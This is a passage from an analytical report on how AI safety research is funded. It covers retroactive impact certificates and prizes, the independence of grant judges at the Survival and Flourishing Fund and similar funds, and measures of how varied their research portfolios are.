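The submission closest to contrarian research was a chapter of a doctoral thesis on the complexity of human values. Christiano and Grace were too uncertain and skeptical about its content to evaluate it in detail. Another buyer thought the chapter had high value but bought a share of the parties instead.

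Before the last round, the scheme had spent only $5,000 of its planned $10,000, and few new people were applying. *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015) said the evaluations would remain "unapologetically arbitrary, rough, and biased". The trial shows that recognising successful research can be nearly as hard as predicting it. But it is weak evidence on whether such payments encourage new research, because the sums were tiny and sellers had mostly done the work before they could have expected payment.

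### Bringing in investors

Alexander and Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company that Manifund grew out of, added investors in 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for successful projects about forecasting, and an anonymous donor offered another $20,000 if there were enough good projects to buy, according to *Impact Market Mini Grants Update*. Investors funded 18 projects. Six months later, some had collapsed and their investors had lost everything, while others were worth far more than their investors had predicted, according to *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. Five judges, including Alexander, set the final values.

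Investors took on the risk of failure, as the theory requires, but the organisers had picked an easy subject. *What happened to impact markets?*, a retrospective from inside Manifund, explains that they chose forecasting because they felt able to act as final buyers there. People disagree far more about what a good result looks like in AI safety than in forecasting.

The next trial, in 2024, was broader. Alexander had to turn down several AI alignment proposals in an ordinary grants round without fully evaluating them, according to *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024). Some applications went instead to an impact market on Manifund, which listed more than 50 proposals in AI alignment, biotechnology and other fields. Five possible final buyers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, were to award prizes a year later.

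Certificates are meant for situations like this one, where the funder lacked expertise that outsiders might have had. Yet backers put in only about $50,000. The five buyers together gave away at least $5m a year, so a shortage of money among them can't fully explain the low investment. Investors could win only charitable dollars, which they had to give away, so they couldn't profit personally from spotting a talented researcher others had neglected. They also had reason to doubt the buyers, since the Long-Term Future Fund's giving had shrunk sharply by 2025, when the prizes were due.

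Paying investors real profits would create legal problems. A lawyer told Alexander that impact certificates count as unregistered securities, which in the United States would mostly restrict sales to people earning over $200,000 a year. The lawyer also said that buying them would not be tax-deductible.

Manifund began as an attempt to make impact markets happen, but most of its money now moves through regrantors and ordinary donations. *What happened to impact markets* describes offering a session that nobody signed up for, but still says it would be a mistake to write the idea off as a fad.

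### Prizes without investors

The Corrigibility Research Fund also pays for research retroactively, but without investors, at least for now. A corrigible AI system is one designed to help people stay in control of it and correct it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who had never made grants before, runs the fund alone. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) argues that nearly all AI safety money goes to other approaches, and that prizes can buy more research effort per dollar than grants because many people may work in the hope of winning.

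The fund gave $27,000 in prizes in July 2026 and $48,000 at the end of September, according to Manifund. It hopes to add more than $60,000 in December. The July money went to six researchers, an average of $4,500 each. That is a welcome bonus for someone with a salary, but it won't support a newcomer through a year of unpaid work. Researchers who can't afford to wait for a prize will drop out, and they may well include the outsiders with the strangest ideas.

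Harms uses grants to start projects and prizes to reward the ones that go well. The same work can win more than once, possibly in different years. But the grants still require choosing projects in advance. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports over 100 applications for a total of about $2.5m. Eight were funded, for a total of $132,000. Harms would also like researchers to find investors who would fund them in return for a share of later prizes. But the fund might not survive, so those investors would have to discount the prizes heavily.

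Retroactive funding has reached a much larger scale outside AI safety. Optimism, a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper, pays for software and other work that has already benefited its users. Its third round, which ended in January 2024, gave 30 million of its own tokens, then worth roughly $100m, directly to 501 projects, without investors. A project needed votes from at least 17 judges to receive any tokens, and its payment depended on the median amount they proposed. Both rules work against a project that one judge loves and the rest ignore. A large buyer that decides by median vote therefore gives investors little reason to back unusual work.

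### Results that fit a price list

Investors would pay more if they knew what the final buyer wanted, so Alexander considers having the buyer publish prices in advance. A rate of $1,000 per life saved might work for malaria nets. For AI alignment, the buyer could name some earlier insights and offer $500,000 for a comparable one and $100,000 for a lesser one. Alexander concedes that such a scale could subtly discourage unusual work, since it measures everything against familiar successes. A precise scale would also tempt people to do the least that qualifies for payment.

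One of Alexander's reviewers suggested that buyers go through a list of old grants and say what they would have paid for each. Investors would then know the buyer's taste much better, which should raise the price of conventional projects. The price of projects the buyer dislikes would fall, because investors could no longer hope that the buyer was more open-minded than they seemed.

An averted disaster is much harder to sell than a paper or software, because investors have to persuade the buyer that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

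### When harm costs the investors nothing

An impact certificate can't be worth less than zero, so its investors lose no more if the project does terrible harm than if it does nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that this makes impact markets dangerous.

Alexander illustrates this with a $1m malaria project that would do $5m of good but has a 25% chance of side effects costing $100m. On average it leaves the world $20m worse off. Investors who care only about money will still fund it, because they have a 75% chance of collecting $5m and otherwise lose only their $1m stake, which gives an average payout of $3.75m. AI safety has plenty of projects like this, such as an experiment that might reveal a danger but might also speed up the development of risky systems.

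Ordinary grants have a related weakness, since a single over-optimistic funder can launch a harmful project. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think certificates make this much worse, because a project can also attract money on the chance that it happens to turn out well. A certificate's price depends on whichever future buyer will pay the most, so careful buyers do little to hold it down.

Betting against harmful projects doesn't help. A commenter on the post points out that if a harmful project has a 10% chance of a $1m payout, its certificate is worth $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

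One proposed remedy is for the final buyer to pay no more than the project seemed worth at the start, however well it turned out. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that buyers would stick to this cap. Many would prefer to simply buy what they like, and a reckless gamble that succeeds looks wise in hindsight. The cap would also hurt contrarian research, which by definition looked poor to most judges at the start. It would do less damage if buyers judged only whether the project had risked serious harm, which Alexander thinks is easier than judging whether it would work.

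Another commenter suggested that participants put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project turned out to be harmful. In the malaria example, investors would lose the deposit only one time in four, so it would have to exceed $11m for them to lose money on average. Few people could put down $11m to run a $1m project, and a flat deposit of that size would also shut out small, harmless projects.

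Compulsory insurance would be fairer, because its price would depend on the project's risk. An insurer covering the full $100m would need to charge at least $25m for the malaria project, which would stop the project from going ahead, but could charge almost nothing for harmless mathematics. Somebody would still have to recognise the harm afterwards, though, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

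The team then building an impact market replied in the comments that prize contests already reward good luck in the same way, and that anyone with money can offer a prize. They had spent most of a year thinking about the risks and still thought the project was the most useful thing they could do. Their comparison with prizes is fair when payouts are small and one careful person controls them. Harms refuses to fund work likely to speed up AI capabilities noticeably, and he can enforce that because nobody else is buying. That protection would disappear in a large open market unless its operators refused to list risky projects, which would give them a veto much like the one at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

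### If the buyer thinks like everyone else

Whether retroactive funding helps contrarian research depends on why most judges dislike the work. Sometimes they just expect it to fail. Suppose a researcher claims to have a way of catching AI models that lie, and nearly everyone doubts it. A working demonstration should change their minds. Even a final buyer with conventional taste would then pay for the work, and an investor who understood the method early and backed it would make a profit. Retroactive funding can help a lot in such cases, provided the demonstration comes soon enough.

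Judges may also dislike research because they wouldn't care much if it succeeded. A funder who thinks that mathematical theories of agents have no bearing on real AI systems won't pay for a new theorem, however good it is. Many disagreements between supporters of different research agendas are of this kind, and a conventional buyer will still hold the same view when the project is finished. The organisers of the Impact Purchase, for example, still doubted the content of the thesis chapter even though it was already written.

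A funder with unconventional views can help contrarian research, as the Corrigibility Research Fund does for an approach that Harms considers neglected. In the discussion of *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms says some of the prize money will go to a critic of corrigibility. But the fund is unlikely to support theory that would seem too esoteric to someone like Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, or ideas that don't fit current machine learning.

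Several buyers with different tastes would be better still. If five buyers each have an independent 20% chance of recognising the contrarian success in the pricing example, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and the certificate's price rises from $3,500 to about $11,800. This works like a champion rule applied at the end of a project. If the five buyers have the same taste, the price barely rises. Alexander expected something close to this second case, because effective altruist funders share values and cooperate so closely that their prices might look like collusion.

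Investors could also bet that people in the field will eventually change their minds, or try to persuade them. But an investor who requires a 26% annual return needs ten times the stake back after ten years, so even if the buyer were certain to value the work by then, the $25,000 certificate would sell for about $5,000. And if some buyer already values the work, the researcher would usually be better off with a grant.

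## How independent are the judges of one another?

A fund gains little from adding judges who share the same taste. Twelve people who read the same essays, know the same applicants and depend on the same donor may make much the same mistakes. How much that matters depends on how the fund combines their opinions.

### The cost of shared mistakes

Suppose each judge's estimate of a project is its true value plus an error. The correlation between two judges' errors, *r*, is 0 if one error tells you nothing about the other and 1 if the two always match. The average of *n* judges' estimates is then as accurate as the average of

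*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Twelve judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Recruiting more people like them barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which in this case is 2.

A champion rule depends on how far the most enthusiastic judge's score is above the typical judge's. If the judges' errors have correlation *r*, that lead is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). The part of the error that all the judges share raises or lowers every score equally, so only the part private to each judge can put one score above the rest.

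| Correlation | Twelve judges' average is worth | Top judge's expected lead, in standard deviations | Independent judges giving the same lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 judges | 1.63 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 1.55 | about 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 1.41 | about 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.15 | about 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 2 or 3 |

Correlation between judges weakens the champion rule less than it weakens averaging, but the effect is still large. In the earlier ten-judge example, the chance that at least one judge backs the contrarian project falls from 65% to about 40% if the judges' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. Correlation also brings scores closer together, which reduces the winner's curse, since the top judge's lead is partly error. But the error that all the judges share remains, and nobody on the panel is likely to notice it.

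These formulas assume that the judges are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and, for the champion rule, that errors follow a bell curve. In real panels, some groups of judges agree more with each other than with the rest. If the judges within each of SFF's three tracks always gave the same judgments, but independently of the other two tracks, the average of its six Main, three Freedom and three Fairness judges would be only as accurate as the average of about 2.7 independent judges.

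Nobody can calculate *r* for these panels without knowing what the projects were really worth. It can't be inferred from agreement alone, because two excellent judges will often agree when both are right. That leaves indirect evidence: who the judges are, who pays for their grants, and how often they choose differently.

### Who the judges are

SFF named six of its twelve Recommenders in 2024 and nine in 2025. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, on the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman, on the Fairness Track, were named in both years. No Main Track judge was named in both years, though some of the anonymous judges may have served in both.

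Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November 2026, according to Manifund. At least four of them have also judged for SFF: Mowshowitz, Habryka, Scott Alexander and Nate Soares. Some of the fifteen have close ties to each other. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which another evaluator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded. Caleb Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund, whose head, Lowe Lundin, is also an evaluator.

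Manifund's regrantors are mostly different people. Of the ten it announced for 2025, only Richard Ngo is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator, and none is among SFF's named judges for 2024 or 2025. But four of the ten worked for organisations that SFF recommended for grants in those years: Apollo Research, METR, the AI Futures Project and Longview. SFF also recommended $530,000 for the ARM Fund and $90,000 for Manifund itself in 2024, and $1.3m for Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025. A judge on one route is often an applicant on another, which gives judges a reason to be lenient with colleagues who may judge them the next year.

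The way programs recruit judges tends to keep the circle small. Lightspeed Grants, a fund Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023, chose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for having networks that included applicants and their references, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Manifund often turns to former regrantors and successful grantees. It published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026, with a category for people who would extend its network to other fields, countries or age groups. The only person in that category was a college student on leave to work at an AI safety research centre, and Manifund said it could use more people like that.

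Mowshowitz observed that most of the money in SFF's late-2021 round went to organisations with explicit ties to effective altruism. This is consistent with the above but is weak evidence that the judges share errors, because those organisations may have been the best applicants or most of the applicants. SFF has also since added two tracks with separate judges.

Lack of time may also make judges more alike. SFF expects Recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 panel had more than 200 applications, which leaves about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time. A judge with nine minutes will rely on an applicant's reputation or a colleague's notes, which are also available to the other judges. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their areas, so each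 project should get fewer but better-informed opinions.

One person's opinion can also count more than once. Mowshowitz judges for SFF and Lightcone Commons and also publishes a yearly guide to charities for private donors. A reader who follows the guide could trigger a matching pledge that Mowshowitz helped recommend. The charity would then seem to have two independent supporters, although both decisions would rest on Mowshowitz's judgment.

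### Who pays

Tallinn and Moskovitz, who is also behind Coefficient Giving, supply most of the money on the larger many-judge routes. When Habryka launched *Lightcone Commons*, the tentative commitments for its first round came to about $24m, including $10m from Tallinn and about $5m from Moskovitz. Tallinn's offer was conditional on other funders putting in $10m. The ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund offered about $2m each. Both had received grants from Tallinn through SFF, so some of his money may also have reached the platform through them.

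A shared donor can make judges more alike even without telling them what to fund. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a judge from the 2026 round, describes the S-process as a competition among Recommenders to convince the funders. A judge who wants to direct more money therefore has a reason to make arguments those funders find persuasive. The critique still rates the decisions as moderately good, probably achieving over half the value a better system could get from the same budget.

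A second donor can add some variety even with the same judges, because each donor decides which judges to trust. SFF's round at the end of 2023 had two Funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The Future Society got $365,000 from the institute and $11,000 from Tallinn, while the Oxford China Policy Lab got $252,000 from the institute and $1,000 from Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Part of the gap may be because once one donor had given money, the other had less reason to.

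Separate donors can also run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving might all have to cut back at once. One commenter on Chen's questions guessed that there was a more than 10% chance of an 80% fall within two years. Another comment suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would then be worth less.

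It is harder to tell how independent the money for Manifund's regranting is, because its main donor in 2023 was anonymous and Manifund did not name the donors when it announced the 2025 program. Self-funded regrantors should add more independent money in 2026, but Manifund hopes some of them will be employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose wealth also depends on AI. *Why self-fund your regranting* also offers them a Discord server, dinners and meetups with the other regrantors. These probably help them find projects, but people who talk regularly tend to develop similar views.

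### How differently the tracks choose

SFF publishes how much each track gave to each recipient, so its tables are the best public record of disagreement among judges. The counts below leave out the synthetic judge unless it was the only one to recommend a grant.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants listed | 80 | 88 |
| Backed by one track | 54 | 33 |
| Backed by two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| Backed by all three | 3 | 9 |
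| Backed only by the synthetic judge | 3 | 0 |
| One-track grants' share of the money | 52% | 16% |

In 2024 two thirds of the grants had support from only one track, so the tracks seemed largely independent of one another. In 2025 the share fell to 38%, and the single-track grants averaged about $166,000, compared with $525,000 for the rest.

Bigger budgets, especially on the Freedom Track, could have increased the overlap even if the judges had not become more alike. Judges fund their favorites first and the projects that everybody likes later, so the same judges will fund more of the same projects when they have more money.

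MIRI's 2025 grant shows how a single row can mislead. It included $1.56m from the Freedom Track but only $46,000 from the Main Track. Two of the six Main Track judges were Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's president and chief executive. SFF's conflict rule stops judges from funding their own organisations, so the two judges on the track most likely to favor MIRI could not support it.

Conflicts of interest may not explain the whole gap. In 2024 none of the named Main Track judges worked at MIRI, and the track gave it nothing. But the Freedom Track gave MIRI only $54,000 that year and 29 times as much in 2025, although at least two of its three judges served in both years. Grant size depends on the judges' budget and how much the applicant can use, as well as on the judges' opinion of the work.

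Turn-taking can also make judges who agree about a project look as if they disagree. Suppose A and B have $60,000 each and give project P identical curves, with the first dollar worth 10 units and the value of each further dollar falling to zero at $100,000. A likes nothing else. B also likes project R, whose first dollar is worth 12 units and whose curve falls to zero at $200,000. Because A gives everything to P, B always values the next dollar to R more than the next dollar to P, and gives everything to R. The published table would show P receiving $60,000 from A and nothing from B. If A left the panel, B would give P $10,000.

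The synthetic judge, which averages all twelve opinions, sometimes shows agreement that isn't visible in the track columns. In 2025, FAR AI, a research organisation, got $63,000 from the Main Track, $10,000 from Freedom and $170,000 from Fairness, while the synthetic judge's allocation was $676,000. Many judges probably liked FAR AI, but few put it first.

Some differences come from the judges' instructions. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the judges on the special tracks focus on freedom or fairness. In 2025 the Main Track gave $754,000 to SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and the other tracks gave it nothing. That difference may reflect the tracks' purposes more than any judge's view of SecureBio.

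The tables also leave out every application that all the judges turned down, and shared blind spots would do the most damage among those. In 2026 SFF's judges considered more than 200 applications and the fund recommended 115 grants. A judge may have wanted to fund some of the others and SFC declined to make the grant, but most probably had no judge willing to fund them.

Comparing two panels has similar problems. Lightspeed Grants and SFF's round at the end of 2023 had different judges but similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both. Lightspeed recommended about 95 grants and SFF 33, with only ten recipients in common. But SFF set its amounts after seeing Lightspeed's, to avoid giving anyone too much, so a project that both panels strongly favored could get all its money from Lightspeed.

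Differences that last more than one round are better evidence. MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, got $639,000 from the Main Track in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, and nothing from the other tracks in either year. The Freedom Track's decision to give MATS nothing is stronger evidence in 2025 than in 2024, because by then the track had plenty of money. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, got $213,000 from the Freedom Track in 2024 and $211,000 in 2025, while the Main Track gave it $7,000 over the two years.

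Public objections don't depend on turn-taking. In 2025 two or more judges disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still got $667,000. Only three of the 168 grants in 2024 and 2025 have an asterisk marking public objections. Either judges rarely object to a grant, or they prefer to keep their objections among themselves.

The Fairness Track shows the clearest sign of a separate network. Of the seven organisations that it alone funded in 2024, four were university groups, at Brown, Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Rhode Island. None of the seven had a Speculation Grant, the usual way into a round, so the Recommenders probably added them directly. In 2025 the track alone funded only three organisations, and all three had Speculation Grants. Judges from another field seem to add most when they can bring in applicants as well as choose among those the existing network has let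 through.

### Finding judges who differ

The averaging formula shows why a fund should look for outsiders. If twelve judges' errors correlate at 0.5, together they are worth 1.85 independent judges, and a thirteenth from the same network raises that to only 1.86. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.85 if the fund gave each opinion its ideal weight. SFF's synthetic judge weights everyone equally, so the figure would be only 2.14. A separate budget, like the ones the Fairness judges have, keeps the majority's opinions from outweighing an outsider's.

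Lightcone Commons lets donors bring their own evaluators, who could include people Habryka would never have thought of. It also encourages evaluators to show their work to each other and to the funders. That should expose bad arguments, but an evaluator who reads a respected colleague's assessment before forming an opinion may repeat it.

A fund can limit this by collecting scores before any discussion. The S-process largely does so, since Recommenders enter first estimates before their main debates and revise them afterwards. SFF lets them publish both versions if they protect applicants' privacy and other judges' anonymity. If enough of them did, outsiders could see how closely the first scores matched and how much closer they became after discussion. The scores wouldn't show whether judges agreed because of a shared insight or a shared error, but they would be much better evidence of how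 independent the judges are than the final grants.

Choosing judges at random makes them more independent of one another only if the pool is wide. Tallinn's partly random choice of the 2021 panel probably stopped the same few favorites from serving every time, but it could not bring in anyone he had never heard of. Drawing from a longer list, with nominations from several fields, would increase independence more, although some of those judges would know much less about AI safety.

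Defenders of a close network can reply that the judges' knowledge of applicants justifies the loss of independence. Applicants have every reason to oversell themselves, as Habryka points out, and facts about them are scattered. Someone who has worked with an applicant may know that the applicant's last project failed, or that a clumsy proposal comes from an unusually able researcher. Lightspeed wanted evaluators who knew applicants and their references, and using such evaluators may be the quickest way to get reliable information when making small grants to unknown people.

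How much accuracy a fund should give up for independence depends on how it combines its judges' ratings. Twelve independent outsiders could each make errors two and a half times as large as those of the twelve insiders, and their average would still be slightly more accurate. Under a champion rule, those outsiders would make much worse grants than the insiders would, because the fund would act on whichever of them overrated a project most. A fund that relies on champions needs people who know a different part of the field well, as may have been true of the judges who brought in the university labs.

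## Are the portfolios more diverse?

If judges know different parts of the field, their grants should be spread over more research agendas than a single foundation's. Testing this requires labelling the grants, measuring how varied they are, and considering what is missing from the public lists.

### Measuring variety

A common way to measure a portfolio's diversity is to square each agenda's share of the money, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. A fund that splits its money 50/30/20 among three agendas scores 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, which makes it as diverse as a fund split equally among 2.6 agendas. An equal three-way split scores 3, and a 90/5/5 split scores only 1.2. The sum of the squares is the chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same agenda.

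This effective number of agendas treats every pair of agendas as equally different. Suppose the two largest in the 50/30/20 split are both kinds of interpretability and the third is agent foundations. Give each pair a distance between 0 and 1, say 0.2 for the two kinds of interpretability and 1 for either of them and agent foundations. The average distance between two random dollars is then

2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.38

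and the effective number, now 1/(1 − 0.38), falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

The hard part is choosing the distances between agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* maps the field agenda by agenda, usually with the problems each one is meant to solve, a rough headcount and its funders. One could set the distance between two agendas at 1 minus the fraction of their problems that they share. But that rule puts agent foundations as far (0.5) from the learning-theoretic agenda, another mathematical theory of agents, as from sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Few researchers would accept that. A better rule would give more weight to sharing a rare problem. For example, the review's website lists only six agendas that address corrigibility, but 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

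The overlap between two funders is the sum, across agendas, of the smaller of their two funding shares. Two funds that split their money 50/30/20 and 20/30/50 across the same three agendas overlap by 70%. They may still have no grantee in common, so it helps to check overlap by recipient too.

### What can distort the count

The answer depends largely on how grants are labelled. About 86% of the money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and the rest to other causes, such as fertility and forecasting. That gives the round an effective number of 1.3 causes. A rougher count for 2024 puts AI at about three quarters, so by that measure the fund is getting narrower. But the 2025 round looks much more varied when AI is split into agendas. Automatic labelling doesn't remove this problem. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags in Trace,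 its database of over 4,500 AI safety grants worth $2.8 billion, and that the tags may be wrong.

General support also makes it hard to tell which agenda a grant funds, and nearly every grant in the 2025 round is general support. Arb lists SFF's $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety under research on models' values, although nothing ties the money to that work. In September 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $28.7m over three years for FAR.AI. The grant text, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, covers a larger research team, an internship and fellowship program, and a governance team, so any single label for the grant would be partly wrong.

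Bigger portfolios look more varied even when the funders' preferences are the same. Suppose ten agendas are equally popular and all grants are the same size. A fund that makes five grants at random will have an effective number of agendas of about 3.6, and one that makes 100 will have about 9.2. A fairer measure is the chance that two different grants from the same fund share an agenda, which on average does not depend on how many grants the fund makes.

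Public data also omit some grants. Manifund names three recent Coefficient Giving commitments that are missing from Coefficient's public database: $160m for Resolution, more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they roughly equal the total on Coefficient's main AI list for 2026 as of November. Grants from small funds can be even harder to find. Trace estimates that AISTOF has given a total of $47m, but can itemise only 9% of it.

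Finally, a grant adds no variety if it only replaces another funder's money. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025. If Coefficient would otherwise have given FAR.AI that money, SFF's grant frees Coefficient to spend it on its own next choice. We can't tell from public grant lists how often this happens.

### Two many-judge portfolios compared

The table sorts technical research grants from SFF's 2025 round and Manifund's 2025 regranting cycle under Arb's seven broad headings. Each recipient appears under the heading where Arb lists it or its staff. If Arb lists neither, the recipient appears under the heading that best fits its description. The table excludes training programs, events, travel, policy and public communication. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

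| Kind of research | SFF | Manifund regrants |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: changing or policing how models behave | **1,491**: FAR.AI 919, Center for AI Safety 289, Center on Long-Term Risk 200, Compassion in Machine Learning 83 | **152**: Compassion in Machine Learning 30, isolating weapons knowledge 29, "model tinkering" 21, Luthien 20, subliminal learning 19, six others 33 |
| White-box: interpretability | **276**: Timaeus | **39**: TransformerLens 18, four others 21 |
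| Safety by construction: designs that come with guarantees | **0** | **40**: standalone world-models |
| Make AI solve it: using AI to study or supervise AI | **0** | **55**: Transluce 40, Coordinal 15 |
| Theory | **2,015**: eight agent-foundations grants 1,795, Topos Institute 220 | **90**: acausal research 80, virtue-ethical rationality 10 |
| Multi-agent: groups of AIs and people | **1,056**: ACS Research 706, Meaning Alignment Institute 149, a Toronto lab 101, Plurality Institute 100 | **5**: Agent Island |
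| Evaluations | **1,681**: Palisade 1,133, METR 548 | **291**: Lyptus 150, Inspect Evals 50, cyberattack skills 41, Inspect software 20, modelling of test results 19, three others 11 |
| Total | **6,519** | **672** |
| Effective number, by dollars | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Effective number, by project, adjusted for size | 3.9 | 4.6 |

SFF's portfolio looks more varied when measured by dollars, and Manifund's when measured by projects. The main reason for the difference is a $150,000 grant from one Manifund regrantor, Joel Becker, to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney. Without that grant, Manifund's figure by dollars would be 4.8. Manifund's regrantors funded all seven kinds of research with a tenth as much money as SFF spent on technical research, though two of the seven kinds had only one project each.

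SFF's score depends heavily on how some recipients are labelled. Moving FAR.AI to interpretability would raise it from 4.1 to 4.4, and adding MIRI's $1.6m as theory would lower it to 3.4. The table leaves out MIRI because, although it was once the main home of agent foundations, it now works mostly on policy and public communication. The table also leaves out ten recipients whose work is hard to classify and who received about $3m in total. The largest is PIBBSS, which mixes research with training.

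The two portfolios overlap by 67% in the kinds of research they fund, but the only clear match among recipients in the table is Compassion in Machine Learning, which tries to make models care about animals. Regrantors funded similar kinds of technical work to SFF, but they funded different and usually much smaller teams.

In policy and field-building, however, the portfolios overlap. At least seven organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 also received regrants, totalling about $695,000, over a third of the cycle's money. All but one work mainly on strategy, communication, journalism or field-building. Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and the team behind AI Digest received most of that money.

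Most of the money also goes to these other kinds of work. The technical grants in the table make up only 19% of SFF's round and about a third of the regrants, although roughly 600 of the about 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025 did technical research. Some of the regrantors' most unusual grants also went to these other kinds of work, including $100,000 towards a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI and $10,000 towards a musical. Few large foundations would have found these projects, but the projects broaden the field's public communication, not its research.

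### Setting them beside Coefficient Giving

A similar breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants would be much less reliable. The public list from when it was called Open Philanthropy gives each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not its research agenda, and some titles are just "General Support". For 2025, the list for its main AI fund totals $324.3m across 189 grants, less than the $351m Coefficient says it committed that year to technical safety, security and field-building alone.

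Arb's map allows a rougher comparison because it lists funders for most agendas. The table shows how many of 61 agendas each funder is listed under. It leaves out evaluations and one of Arb's six multi-agent agendas, which is about aligning institutions and economies as well as single AIs. It combines Jaan Tallinn's personal giving with SFF's.

| Kind of research | Agendas | Name Coefficient Giving | Name SFF or Tallinn |
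|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| White-box | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 61 | 18 | 9 |
| Effective number | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Coefficient's agendas are more concentrated than the field's, mostly in work on today's models, while SFF's are slightly less concentrated than the field's. The size effect can't explain the gap between the two funders, because Coefficient has more agendas and so should look more varied.

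But the map is clearly incomplete. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and it may know Coefficient's grants better than other funders' because Coefficient paid for the review. Twelve of the 61 agendas name no funder at all. One of these is control, which Redwood Research studies, yet Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood is funded by a $36m grant from Coefficient. Four of the theory agendas with no named funder include people or groups that SFF funded in 2025.

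With those five gaps filled in, Coefficient has 19 agendas and an effective number of 2.9, while SFF has 13 agendas and an effective number of 3.9. The difference remains, but it reflects how many agendas each funder funds rather than how much it spends on them, since a $20,000 grant counts the same as a $20m grant. SFF also doesn't seem to avoid the agendas of Coefficient, the larger funder. The two share five agendas, and 13 and 19 agendas drawn at random from 61 would share about four.

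### Money for agent foundations

When people say that large funders neglect theory, they most often mention agent foundations. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended eight grants that were clearly for agent foundations or closely related theory.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
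| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $128,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | $79,000 |
| Total | $1,795,000 |

The $1.8m is 5.2% of the round. Adding the Topos Institute and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute would bring the total to $2.1m, and adding MIRI too would make it $3.7m. Only $70,000 of the $1.8m depended on matching donations, so most of these researchers did not have to find other donors first.

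The agenda's share also changes a lot from year to year. In the 2024 round, grants that fit the same label totaled about $114,000, or 0.6% of the money: $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research and $11,000 for a study of what drives goal-directed thinking. A comparison based on 2024 would have shown that SFF gave almost nothing to agent foundations.

The 2025 results suggest that agent foundations was fairly popular within SFF and did not depend on a few enthusiastic judges. The Freedom Track supported all eight grants and the Main Track supported seven. The synthetic judge, which stands in for the average opinion, supplied 19% of the money for agent foundations but only 10% of the money in the whole round. If agent foundations counts as contrarian, it is only relative to the views of funders outside SFF.

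Coefficient does fund some theory. Arb lists it as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda, along with SFF and two British government bodies, though only about three people work on that agenda. Open Philanthropy also funded research on AI safety and computational complexity at the University of Texas at Austin. If the $10m for Tsimerman's institute goes to mathematical work, it would be more than five times SFF's 2025 total for agent foundations. Coefficient may be more willing to fund theory by established academics than by independent researchers, but these few grants are weak evidence of that.

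### Which agendas depend on many judges?

An agenda can take up much of a small fund's portfolio and still get most of its money from elsewhere. SFF spent 31% of its identifiable technical money on theory, but Coefficient would match that sum by spending 0.6% of its 2025 AI list. To find contrarian funding, one has to trace where each agenda's money came from.

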